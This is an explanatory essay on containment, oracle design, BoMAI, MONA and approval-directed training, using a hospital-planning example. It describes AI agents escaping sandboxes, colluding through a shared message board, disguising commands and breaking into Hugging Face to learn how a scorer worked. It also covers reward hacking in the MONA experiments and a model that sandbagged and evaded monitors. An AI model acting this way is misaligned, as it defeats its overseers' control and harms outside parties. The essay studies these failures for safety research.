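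Science raises the same difficulty. Yudkowsky thought it more dangerous than proving theorems because people have to understand and judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which means searching for setups with particular effects. He thought a system that only analysed observations it had no part in producing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". LawZero's Predictor, which learns from a fixed dataset, is meant to do roughly this kind of work.

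## How much can isolation and narrow output channels hold back?

When the hospital manager can't check a planner's advice and doesn't know whether the planner has goals, she can still restrict what it can reach. Containment means limiting a system's connections to the world, either by isolating the computer or by narrowing its output. LawZero hopes to train a predictor that has no goals. Containment should still work if that attempt fails and the system would escape given the chance.

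Suppose engineers put the planner on a computer in the hospital basement, with no network connection and only a printer for output. It prints a new rota, the manager adopts it, and this changes where 200 nurses are on Monday. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that even a perfectly isolated oracle affects the world through its answers. An oracle trying to get out might use blackmail or bribery, pretend to be benevolent, or give advice whose side effects eventually led to its release.

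Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another, playing the supervisor, to let it out. The oracle's player won surprisingly often. The games are weak evidence of what a real supervisor would do, since nobody's safety depended on the result, but a very capable system might also be more persuasive than the players were. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid estimating how likely the oracle is to succeed. They assume the worst, which is that at least one possible output would lead to the oracle's release and that the oracle would choose it over any other, so safety depends on whether that output is available.

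### How much a few answers can select

A yes-or-no answer can convey one of two messages, and each further answer doubles the number of possible messages. Twenty answers can therefore convey any one of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ messages. A page of 2,000 characters, with 32 possible symbols per character, can carry as much information as 10,000 yes-or-no answers. Most such pages would be gibberish, but there would still be far more readable ones than anyone could examine.

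Suppose the manager asks whether to open each of twenty clinics on Saturday, and exactly one of the roughly one million possible patterns of answers would cause a disaster. Coin tosses would produce that pattern about once in a million Saturdays. A system whose objective was to cause the disaster, and which knew the pattern, could produce it on the first Saturday. In general, $k$ yes-or-no answers can make an outcome up to $2^k$ times as likely as random answers would.

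A narrow channel protects the manager mainly by keeping the number of possible messages small enough to check. If she asks one yes-or-no question, she can think through both possible answers beforehand. Twenty questions are already too many, because they have about a million possible patterns of answers, and checking those at one minute each would take her two years without sleep.

Restricting how many answers an AI system can give doesn't limit what is at stake, because that depends on what people decide to do with each answer. A single "yes" could determine whether people evacuate a hospital.

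### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a list that people have judged safe in advance. The most extreme version answers a single question with yes or no. To allow more general answers, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. That estimate would be a guess for a very capable system, so a list that people have read is easier to justify.

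The oracle also needs a reason to choose well. In one example, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. If its choice comes in position $r$ out of $n$, its reward is

$$R = \frac{n-r}{n-1}.$$

With 11 companies, the oracle gets a reward of 1 for the best choice, 0.9 for the second best and 0 for the worst. Other questions have no obvious measure of success. For a list of research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgment is entirely subjective. The manager could similarly take five rotas her staff had already approved and try the oracle's recommendation on one ward and a random one on another.

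An oracle's reward must depend on one answer at a time. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions might give a series of answers that were harmless separately but led to its escape when combined. Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and five bits can distinguish only 32. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, but nobody has judged the 1,024 combinations safe. If people can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle, the first gains nothing by colluding. But if they can only check the complete answer, the two oracles could gain by together producing a dangerous message.

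Unlike the counterfactual oracle, a low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded when people read its answer. It could therefore name a company whose shares will rise only because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

An oracle made safe in this way can't offer a new idea. The manager can't get a sixth rota or an explanation, and she can't learn that all five rotas are bad unless somebody put that answer on the list. The reviewers may also approve a dangerous rota without realising it. If an undetected infection is spreading among the nurses, one of the approved rotas might carry it to every ward, and a hostile system that inferred this could choose that rota. But the staff could have chosen the same rota by bad luck, so the system can't do worse than a choice people were already willing to make.

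### Locking the operator in

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a box that lets the system inside communicate in full sentences. The system, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a reinforcement learner with the explicit goal of earning reward. The design tries to make the outside world useless for that goal.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first, and every remaining step earns zero. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and the door locks again. BoMAI chooses its words to maximise the expected reward for the current episode alone:

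$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right],$$

where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of episode $i$, and each episode has $m$ steps.

Suppose BoMAI persuaded the operator to walk out and seize a power station for it. All the rewards for that episode would be fixed before she got there, so the power station could help BoMAI only in later episodes, which it ignores. Cohen and colleagues call such a system unambitious and present the design as an exception to instrumental convergence.

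The argument requires BoMAI to have the right beliefs, which it has to learn. It might instead come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally contains. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits the evidence as well as the correct one. But it would give BoMAI a reason to trick the operator into arranging for someone to change that number later.

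Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ memory cells gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of 1,024. The idea is that keeping track of the room takes less memory than keeping track of the room and the world outside it. They call a model benign if, roughly, it represents the current rewards as independent of anything that BoMAI's current actions cause outside the room. Their theorem says that as $\beta$ approaches zero,

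$$\Pr(\text{after some episode, BoMAI always uses a benign model}) \to 1.$$

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The true world is among the models that BoMAI considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the true world.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The physical argument also requires a room that stops information from leaving. The first assumption makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, because BoMAI has to consider a vast set of possible worlds. The memory assumption is plausible but unproved. Cohen and colleagues support it by noting that better-performing agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which is only loosely related to what the theorem needs. The result also concerns the long run and gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen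 and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they describe that argument as hand-waving. A later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), keeps the same room and again claims only that BoMAI is "probably asymptotically unambitious".

Even if the theorem's assumptions hold, the operator has to give every reward before she leaves. The manager couldn't reward BoMAI for how long patients wait in March, only for how good its plan looked while she was locked in, which is close to approval-based training. Cohen and colleagues accept that this rewards convincing answers, and rewards correctness only as far as the operator can recognise it. They think people could find the mistakes and try again, perhaps by asking BoMAI in the next episode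 for the best argument against its own proposal. That works for mistakes that people discover before they do much damage, such as a faulty proof. BoMAI would have no reason to prefer a harmful plan, but a plan chosen for how it looks could still harm patients by accident.

### Is containment mathematically impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021) that the limits of computing make containment impossible in principle. Their proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no single procedure can solve this for every program and every input.

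Suppose somebody had a perfect harm-checker, a program that could always determine whether running any given program would harm people. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and build a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful step only if $T$ stops, so

$$\text{the new program harms people} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

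The harm-checker could then solve the halting problem by checking the new program. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, the harm-checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it depends on a demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. A guard that also blocks some harmless programs doesn't meet this definition, although it may keep everyone safe. For example, a guard could run $T$ for a million steps and reject the new program if $T$ hadn't stopped by then. It would reject some programs that would have run forever without doing harm, but it wouldn't have to solve the halting problem. The low-bandwidth oracle is restrictive in the same way, since it blocks every answer that isn't on the list, including many useful ones.

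The proof also concerns a checker that works for *every* program, but engineers can choose to run only programs they can analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, which proves that a program has certain properties, already works for restricted kinds of program, such as some that schedule trains. They reject this approach for superintelligence because a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language and detailed information about the world. They may be right that the restrictions would make such a machine much less useful, but the theorem doesn't show this.

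The proof isn't specific to superintelligence, either. Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. The same limits apply to the hospital's payroll software, but the hospital can still prevent it from opening the pharmacy door by not connecting it to the lock. The theorem does rule out a perfect filter, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to block some harmless actions too.

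### The July 2026 breach

The clearest recent failure of containment involved ordinary security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got out of the company's test environments in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, and had switched off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

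Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and, in these tests, separate from one another. But the agents could install software through a shared internal service that had its own internet connection. Agents found ways to leave messages for one another in this service and to reach the internet through it.

This had begun by 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for others. Another reached the internet on 26 May. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, erasing the messages, and restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging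 Face disclosed the intrusion into its servers on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alert that led the company to its own agents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from a joint inquiry with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Mistakes in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible. They were supposed to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in, but they inferred from the paper describing the test that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag.

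METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, but also describes their reasoning about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents had obtained their flags, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, although no person had told them to. Wanting to pass gave them a reason to look for anything that might reveal how the test worked. Training may have made this more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them.

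The joint investigation is good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they didn't check OpenAI's separate account. Agents successfully disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, although always on a small scale. People who rely on records to supervise a contained system therefore also have to protect those records.

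### Why the isolation failed

The number of agents made the sandbox's task much harder. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in these tests. If each of 20,000 agents had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%.$$

Because the agents shared a message board, one agent's success was enough for all of them. According to the version of the joint report published by Redwood Research, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, while a few refused. Those that joined recognised that the attack was outside their task, but their reasoning mentioned helping their peers and the value of the research into cheating. Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned that two oracles could combine messages that are harmless separately, and here hundreds of agents combined their discoveries.

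OpenAI also missed its chances to intervene. One of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the crash in July didn't know how significant this was. The company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The breach is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's chatbot would behave this way.

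It doesn't refute Cohen and colleagues' theorem either, because the sandbox met few of the theorem's conditions. Information could leave while the agents were still working, and the outside world contained clues about a score they had not yet received. It also isn't evidence against a narrow oracle, which needs no service for installing software. It does show that a leading developer, while testing its models for dangerous abilities, failed to provide the isolation that the theory assumes, and that its first repair lasted only days.

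Other developers have reported breaches with simpler causes. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to misconfigured tests left connected to the internet. In Meta's case, an outside testing firm had mistakenly given the model internet access, and the model changed another company's internal systems. People had failed to set up the isolation in these cases, so the models did not have to break out of it.

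After the July breach, OpenAI's containment failed again on 20 September, when a model in training got round the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's 18 November safety statement, reports that the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI now says that sandboxes alone can't constrain such models. It has removed live internet access from their training environments and built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would limit how much a model could do after someone noticed a problem, but in July the agents had been active for days before anyone gave such an order.

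OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Much of the isolation from sandboxing ends once staff start using a model. By IT之家's account, employees can then connect it to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on the other protections.

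## Can a human overseer hold the long-term goal while the system takes single steps?

A contained planner can only give advice. The hospital manager would get more help from a system that changed the rota, booked rooms and messaged staff itself, but she doesn't want it to pursue a long-term plan of its own. One proposal is to have the system look only one step ahead while a person judges where each step is likely to lead.

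### Choosing the action an overseer would approve

Christiano suggested this in a 2014 essay that appears on the website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In its example, a person called Hugh oversees a system called Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

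Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay by Christiano, compares this with a goal-directed design. A goal-directed agent has a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes. An approval-directed agent has only $V(a)$, the extent to which its operator would, on reflection, consider $a$ a good action:

$$a_{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(\text{outcome of } a)\big], \qquad a_{\text{approval}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(a)\big].$$

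The manager's wish for shorter waits still influences an approval-directed system, because she rates actions partly by what she expects them to achieve. But the system never ranks outcomes itself. If it predicts a benefit that she wouldn't recognise even after long thought, that benefit doesn't affect its choice.

Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by whichever of the two is less capable. Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh might still want Arthur's help. Arthur only has to predict Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to spend his day giving them. The imagined Hugh can have hours, assistants and powerful computers for every decision. He can also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next, and billions of well-judged small decisions might together produce a system much smarter than he is.

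The main safety argument for this approach is that mistakes do less damage. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur, the system, does sloppy work and people notice. By contrast, a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error.

Hugh still has to choose his ratings sensibly. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would rate waiting 0.995 whether or not the bridge will collapse, Arthur waits.

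Christiano was more worried about a system that developers found by testing many candidates without understanding much about how they worked. A candidate that earned high approval in the tests might not seek approval elsewhere. He thought developers were unlikely to build a whole AI system this way, but training a large neural network is fairly close to it.

### Removing later rewards from training

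In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). The method targets a kind of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Some reward hacking takes only one bad action, but MONA targets the multi-step kind, in which at least two steps have to work together.

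Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step according to its own reward and all the rewards that follow. With $r_t$ as the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ as the discount on later rewards, the credit for a step is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

MONA removes the later terms and adds the overseer's approval:

$$G_t = r^I_t + r^A_t.$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Developers cut each recorded attempt into one-step episodes, add the approval to the rewards and run the usual training algorithm. The overseer must not base the approval on what happened after the step.

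Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when such a system chooses a step, it has an incentive to control the state and reward that immediately follow, but no later ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has an incentive to control all of them. BoMAI also ignored rewards after a cutoff, but its cutoff was the end of an episode and it needed a locked room. Unlike training under LawZero's consequence invariance, MONA rewards a system for consequences, but only those the overseer expects.

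The idea is older than MONA. Byrnes heard a very similar one from Karnofsky and wrote about it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, later adding MONA's name to the title. In that version, developers also keep the system in a box while it is thinking. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the DeepMind team, adds that ordinary chatbot training is already quite similar, since people typically rate one response at a time. The difference between MONA and ordinary training matters more for agents that take many steps before anyone scores the result.

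### An exploit that takes two steps

The manager could train a system on a task with two steps. The system first writes a rule for measuring waits, and she rates the rule. It then proposes changes to the department, and a program scores them using that rule. The rule could start the clock when a patient arrives or when a receptionist registers the patient. Under the second version, registering people late would cut the recorded wait.

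The manager slightly prefers the first rule but hasn't noticed the trick. The rewards are:

| First step | Her rating | Best score at the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the clock at arrival | 0.8 | 0.5, from a better rota | 1.3 |
| Start the clock at registration | 0.7 | 1.0, from late registration | 1.7 |

Once the system happens to try the second rule together with late registration, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with 1.7 (taking $\gamma = 1$). This makes both steps more likely, so the system learns to choose the rule that allows the trick. MONA compares only 0.7 with 0.8, so the system learns to start the clock at arrival. Late registration then has no benefit, so the system learns to improve the rota instead.

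To prevent the trick under ordinary training, the manager would have to rate the second rule more than 0.5 below the first, which she would probably do only if she had spotted the problem. Under MONA, she would only have to rate the second rule slightly lower. But if she had rated the second rule higher because it looked simpler to administer, MONA would have taught the system to choose that rule and then to register people late.

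### The three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings designed to make multi-step reward hacking easy to see. In each setting, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward came from another copy of the model, which rated whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. The second reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the code passed. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The model was already good at coding, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

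After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had produced a model that wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested its code only on a list already in order, and the code returned the list unchanged. The model scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate set of good ones. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set, even though it had also tried trivial tests during training.

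The second experiment used invented loan applications in which the correct decision was always to approve Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Gemini had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. Another model penalised any reference to nationality. Deciding by cash flow was correct 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a system that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

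Ordinary reinforcement learning produced nearly perfect decisions while triggering almost no penalties. The model had learned to describe English applicants more negatively, for instance by emphasizing missing information, and to use that tone as a signal at the second step. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model reached about 70% accuracy, and changing the nationality made no difference. The ordinary model's extra accuracy came entirely from information it wasn't supposed to use.

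The penalty probably did not teach the model to hide nationality. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded the model for mentioning it, and *MONA three month later* reports almost identical results. The team suspects that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so a hidden signal was easier to learn.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA did not. MONA also trained this behavior out of an agent that always blocked the camera at the start. Without an approval signal, however, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

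*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from DeepMind's released data for small neural networks in this setting. Ordinary training produced reward hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7%. MONA produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time and no reward hacking. These figures confirm DeepMind's reported results but don't come from a new run of the neural-network experiment.

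DeepMind's approval signal in the grid came from a program that had already worked out the correct behaviour. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples to distinguish intended behaviour from hacking. The best run still had no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath mostly ran each setting once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an imperfect overseer keeps the system safe, though it suggests that replacing the perfect overseer will take work.

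DeepMind also tried a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but it didn't, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. Early versions of the coding task had the same problem, because the model rarely tried to cheat. The published experiments show that MONA can stop multi-step hacking where it occurs, but they can't show how common such hacking is or how much MONA would lower performance on ordinary tasks.

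### Good steps that the overseer doesn't recognise

MONA could greatly limit a system's performance on tasks where the best steps look wrong to the overseer. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled leading players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would probably not have learned it, since no overseer would have approved it. They think giving up such moves is worthwhile when the reward is unreliable, because people then can't tell whether a baffling step is brilliant or a way of cheating.

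A system trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each possible step, the trained system does at least as well as the expert, because it always picks the best next step and the expert may not. The proof requires exact values, which an overseer can only estimate. But judging a step is often easier than thinking of it, and the system can explain its suggestions.

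A commenter on the team's blog post asked whether an AI overseer could simply choose the actions itself. A team member replied that true performance rose during training in the loan experiment, where the agent and the monitor began as the same model. That is some evidence that the method adds something, although the agent also learned from correct loan decisions that the monitor hadn't supplied.

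Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still find and correct reward hacking, and advised trying more monitoring first. That advice is harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents carried out a long attack to learn how a scorer worked. MONA might have weakened the training that encouraged such probing if an overseer had rated each probe as useless for the assigned task. But DeepMind's language-model experiments lasted only two steps, so they are weak evidence about agents that work for days.

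### Winning approval by persuasion

Under MONA, the system still has a reason to make its current step look good. In the coding task, some models wrote a long list of special cases that returned the expected answer to each test. MONA did not discourage this because it needed only one step, although a penalty for long code made it a poor strategy in that task. Explanations help an honest system win approval for an unusual step, but they also give a dishonest system more ways to mislead the overseer.

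Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in *MONA*, the blog post about the paper, that this is still progress. One step offers fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation than a long plan does, and developers can make steps small enough to limit the harm. This is convincing when the step is moving one nurse's shift, but less so when it is sending an email or running a program, since either can start something that nobody can reverse. Developers would have to choose the size of a step by how much damage it could do, and a more capable system can do more damage in one step.

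Another commenter on the blog post worried that an agent trained to use a computer would learn to impress its judges and become useless. A team member answered with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu, the agent wastes one step, which makes it a little inefficient, but the overseer will then approve going back and clicking on the booking link. The team member also suggested showing the overseer the page that appears right after each click, which would catch many such errors.

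That reply works for mistakes that become obvious at the next step. It doesn't help much if the system persuades the manager that an unsafe staffing level is fine, because she may go on believing it. Christiano's more ambitious answer was to apply approval to the system's internal reasoning too. Hugh would not approve of a calculation about how to exploit his errors, so Arthur wouldn't perform it. This would require people to understand and rate the reasoning inside a neural network, which they can't yet do reliably.

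### When results get back into the approval

An overseer who can't predict where a step will lead may want to try it and see. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan experiment. They had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then based the approval of the summary on the result. The system soon learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone so that the fixed copy would decide correctly. Training no longer passed later rewards back to the first step, but the approval still rewarded the summary for the decision it led to.

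A human overseer can decide whether to approve a step in several ways. The safest is to approve it only if it would help her finish the task herself. She could instead estimate its value assuming the system will carry on, which allows more steps that she couldn't follow through on alone. Finishing the task in a simulator and rating the result is riskier, especially if the system takes the remaining steps. If she waits for the real outcome and bases her approval on that, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

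An overseer can't safely rely on someone else's forecasts to make up for her own poor foresight unless she can follow the reasoning behind them. The blog post says that approval may come from a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders betting on a loan might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and bid the price up without telling anyone why. *MONA three month later* rules out highly accurate forecasts of this kind, because the overseer has to understand why a step would help.

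The manager will also learn from experience. If recorded waits fall after certain steps, she will approve more steps like them, and the next round of training will favour whatever lowered the recorded waits. This feedback is slow and passes through her judgement, so she has some chance of noticing a trick. The feedback would be faster and harder to notice if a company regularly retrained an AI overseer on the results of the steps it had approved.

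### Learning the overseer's goal

Even perfect one-step training doesn't guarantee a system that plans only one step ahead. To predict which rota changes the manager will approve, the system needs information about what she is trying to achieve. It might come to steer toward short waits itself, especially if that is a simple way to predict her approval. It could then take a step that looks routine to her but commits the hospital to its plan.

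The blog post accepts this possibility, which it credits largely to Ngo's arguments against myopic training, but argues that MONA's rewards give a system no incentive to make such plans, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning rewards them directly. If the plan required a step that the manager rated poorly, training would also push against it. This is an advantage over ordinary training, but it doesn't help if the manager approves of every step towards a learned goal, or if the goal affects behaviour only after training has stopped. The experiments didn't test either case. The agent that unlearned its camera trick was a small network in a grid, and its bad behaviour appeared during training, where low approval could correct it.

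## Is a goal written in an instruction outside the system?

A system trained on approval has to infer from the manager's ratings what she wants. She could instead write her goal in a file that the system reads before every step. She might write that the system should get the average wait below two hours, never delay an urgent case, and ask before changing anyone's shift. She can read, correct or delete this goal, which she can't do with a preference in the weights.

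### Agents that keep their goals in a file

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are much easier to make safe. A language agent, in their sense, is a scaffold that repeatedly calls a language model to do separate pieces of thinking, such as making a plan and revising it. The scaffold stores the agent's goals in ordinary language. The agent then behaves as though it had beliefs and desires, so people can predict it much as they predict one another. They point out that the argument works whether or not the beliefs and desires are real.

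Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this helps with three problems. The first is reward misspecification. The robot that stood a Lego brick on end was following a badly chosen formula, and a language agent doesn't need a formula. The second is goal misgeneralization, where training on examples instils the wrong goal, as it did in the agent that gathered keys and ignored the chests. A language agent can instead read its goal in a sentence. The third is that a network's weights are hard to interpret, whereas anyone can open a language agent's file and see what it is trying to do. They conclude that, if AGI arrives, the rise of language agents should make a catastrophe from misaligned AI about ten times less likely.

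Yum objected in 2024 that making AI systems easier to align would probably leave people less safe, because malicious users could do more harm with them. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim covered only catastrophes in which humans lose control of an AGI. That is fair, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky's worry about his tool, since an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal is in the file will also pursue a criminal's goal.

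The claim about readability has become harder to defend. A file shows what an agent is doing only if the agent's actions follow from the text in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. These results show that readable reasoning can be an incomplete record, but not that Astra hides its aims unprompted, since people had asked for concealment in most of the tests.

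However clear the file is, the model still processes every step. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum post said that Christiano had worked on a similar design and worried about attacks on the model at its centre, and that the solutions he proposed had significant drawbacks. The commenter had seen no similar discussion of language agents.

### Setting a target inside the network

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes putting the objective inside the network, where people could find and change it. Wentworth observes that many alignment proposals describe a complicated scheme and then add that it would work much better with great interpretability tools, which help people understand what happens inside a network. He suggests using those tools directly instead. Suppose training has produced a general search process that can look for ways to reach any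 target it is given, and the network also has an internal concept of what people want it to aim at. Developers could then find both and make that concept the target, which he calls retargeting the search.

Sceptics doubt that capable networks contain a search of this kind. Because time is limited, a network would probably use rules of thumb to choose which plans to consider, and do only a little searching among those. Suppose a network learned to cut recorded waits and always compares ten staffing plans. If developers change its target to preventing infections, it will pick whichever of the ten best prevents infections, but all ten will still be the kind of plan that cuts recorded waits. Most of the old goal would remain in how the network chooses which plans to compare.

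The proposal also needs very good tools. If a tool finds only half of a search process, or identifies a concept that only roughly matches what people meant, developers may end up with a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. By contrast, a monitor that detects when a network is processing information about poisons is useful even if it misses many cases.

### What an instruction needs from the model

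The main objection to calling a written goal "outside" is that text does nothing until a system interprets it and acts on it. A network that had only learned to predict text might continue the manager's file with a fourth rule, or with a complaint from the nurses. Its tendency to treat the file as an order comes from later training. If $g$ is the written goal, $s$ the situation and $w$ the weights, the agent chooses action $a$ with probability

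$$\pi_w(a \mid g, s).$$

The manager controls $g$, but she can't read or edit the weights, which determine what the agent does with any given $g$. So even when the content of the goal is outside the system, the disposition to follow it has to be inside.

She can learn something about that disposition by changing the instruction. If she tells the agent to lengthen staff breaks instead of shortening waits, and its behaviour changes to match, the instruction was supplying the objective. Behaviour that stays the same across many instructions is more likely to come from the weights. Suppose the agent tries to keep its access to the booking system under both instructions. It may have learned a goal of keeping access, or access may be useful for both tasks. She could tell the two apart by giving it a task that doesn't need the booking system and asking it to hand the access back.

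### Is obedience easier to instil than good values?

Obedience seems easier to teach than a full set of values. Developers only have to make the system follow the instructions in the file, without listing everything that matters in a hospital. If they forget something, the manager can add a line. If a system's built-in values were incomplete, it would keep acting on them and might have a reason to resist correction. Almost any task can also serve as a training example of following instructions, while examples that test a particular value may be rare.

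However, following an instruction well takes nearly as much knowledge as having good values. To cut waiting times as the manager intends, the agent has to know that she wouldn't want it to turn patients away. Language models often already have this kind of knowledge, as Thorstad found when GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours. The agent doesn't have to care about patients for their own sake, but it does have to act within the manager's wishes as it understands them, including those she didn't write down.

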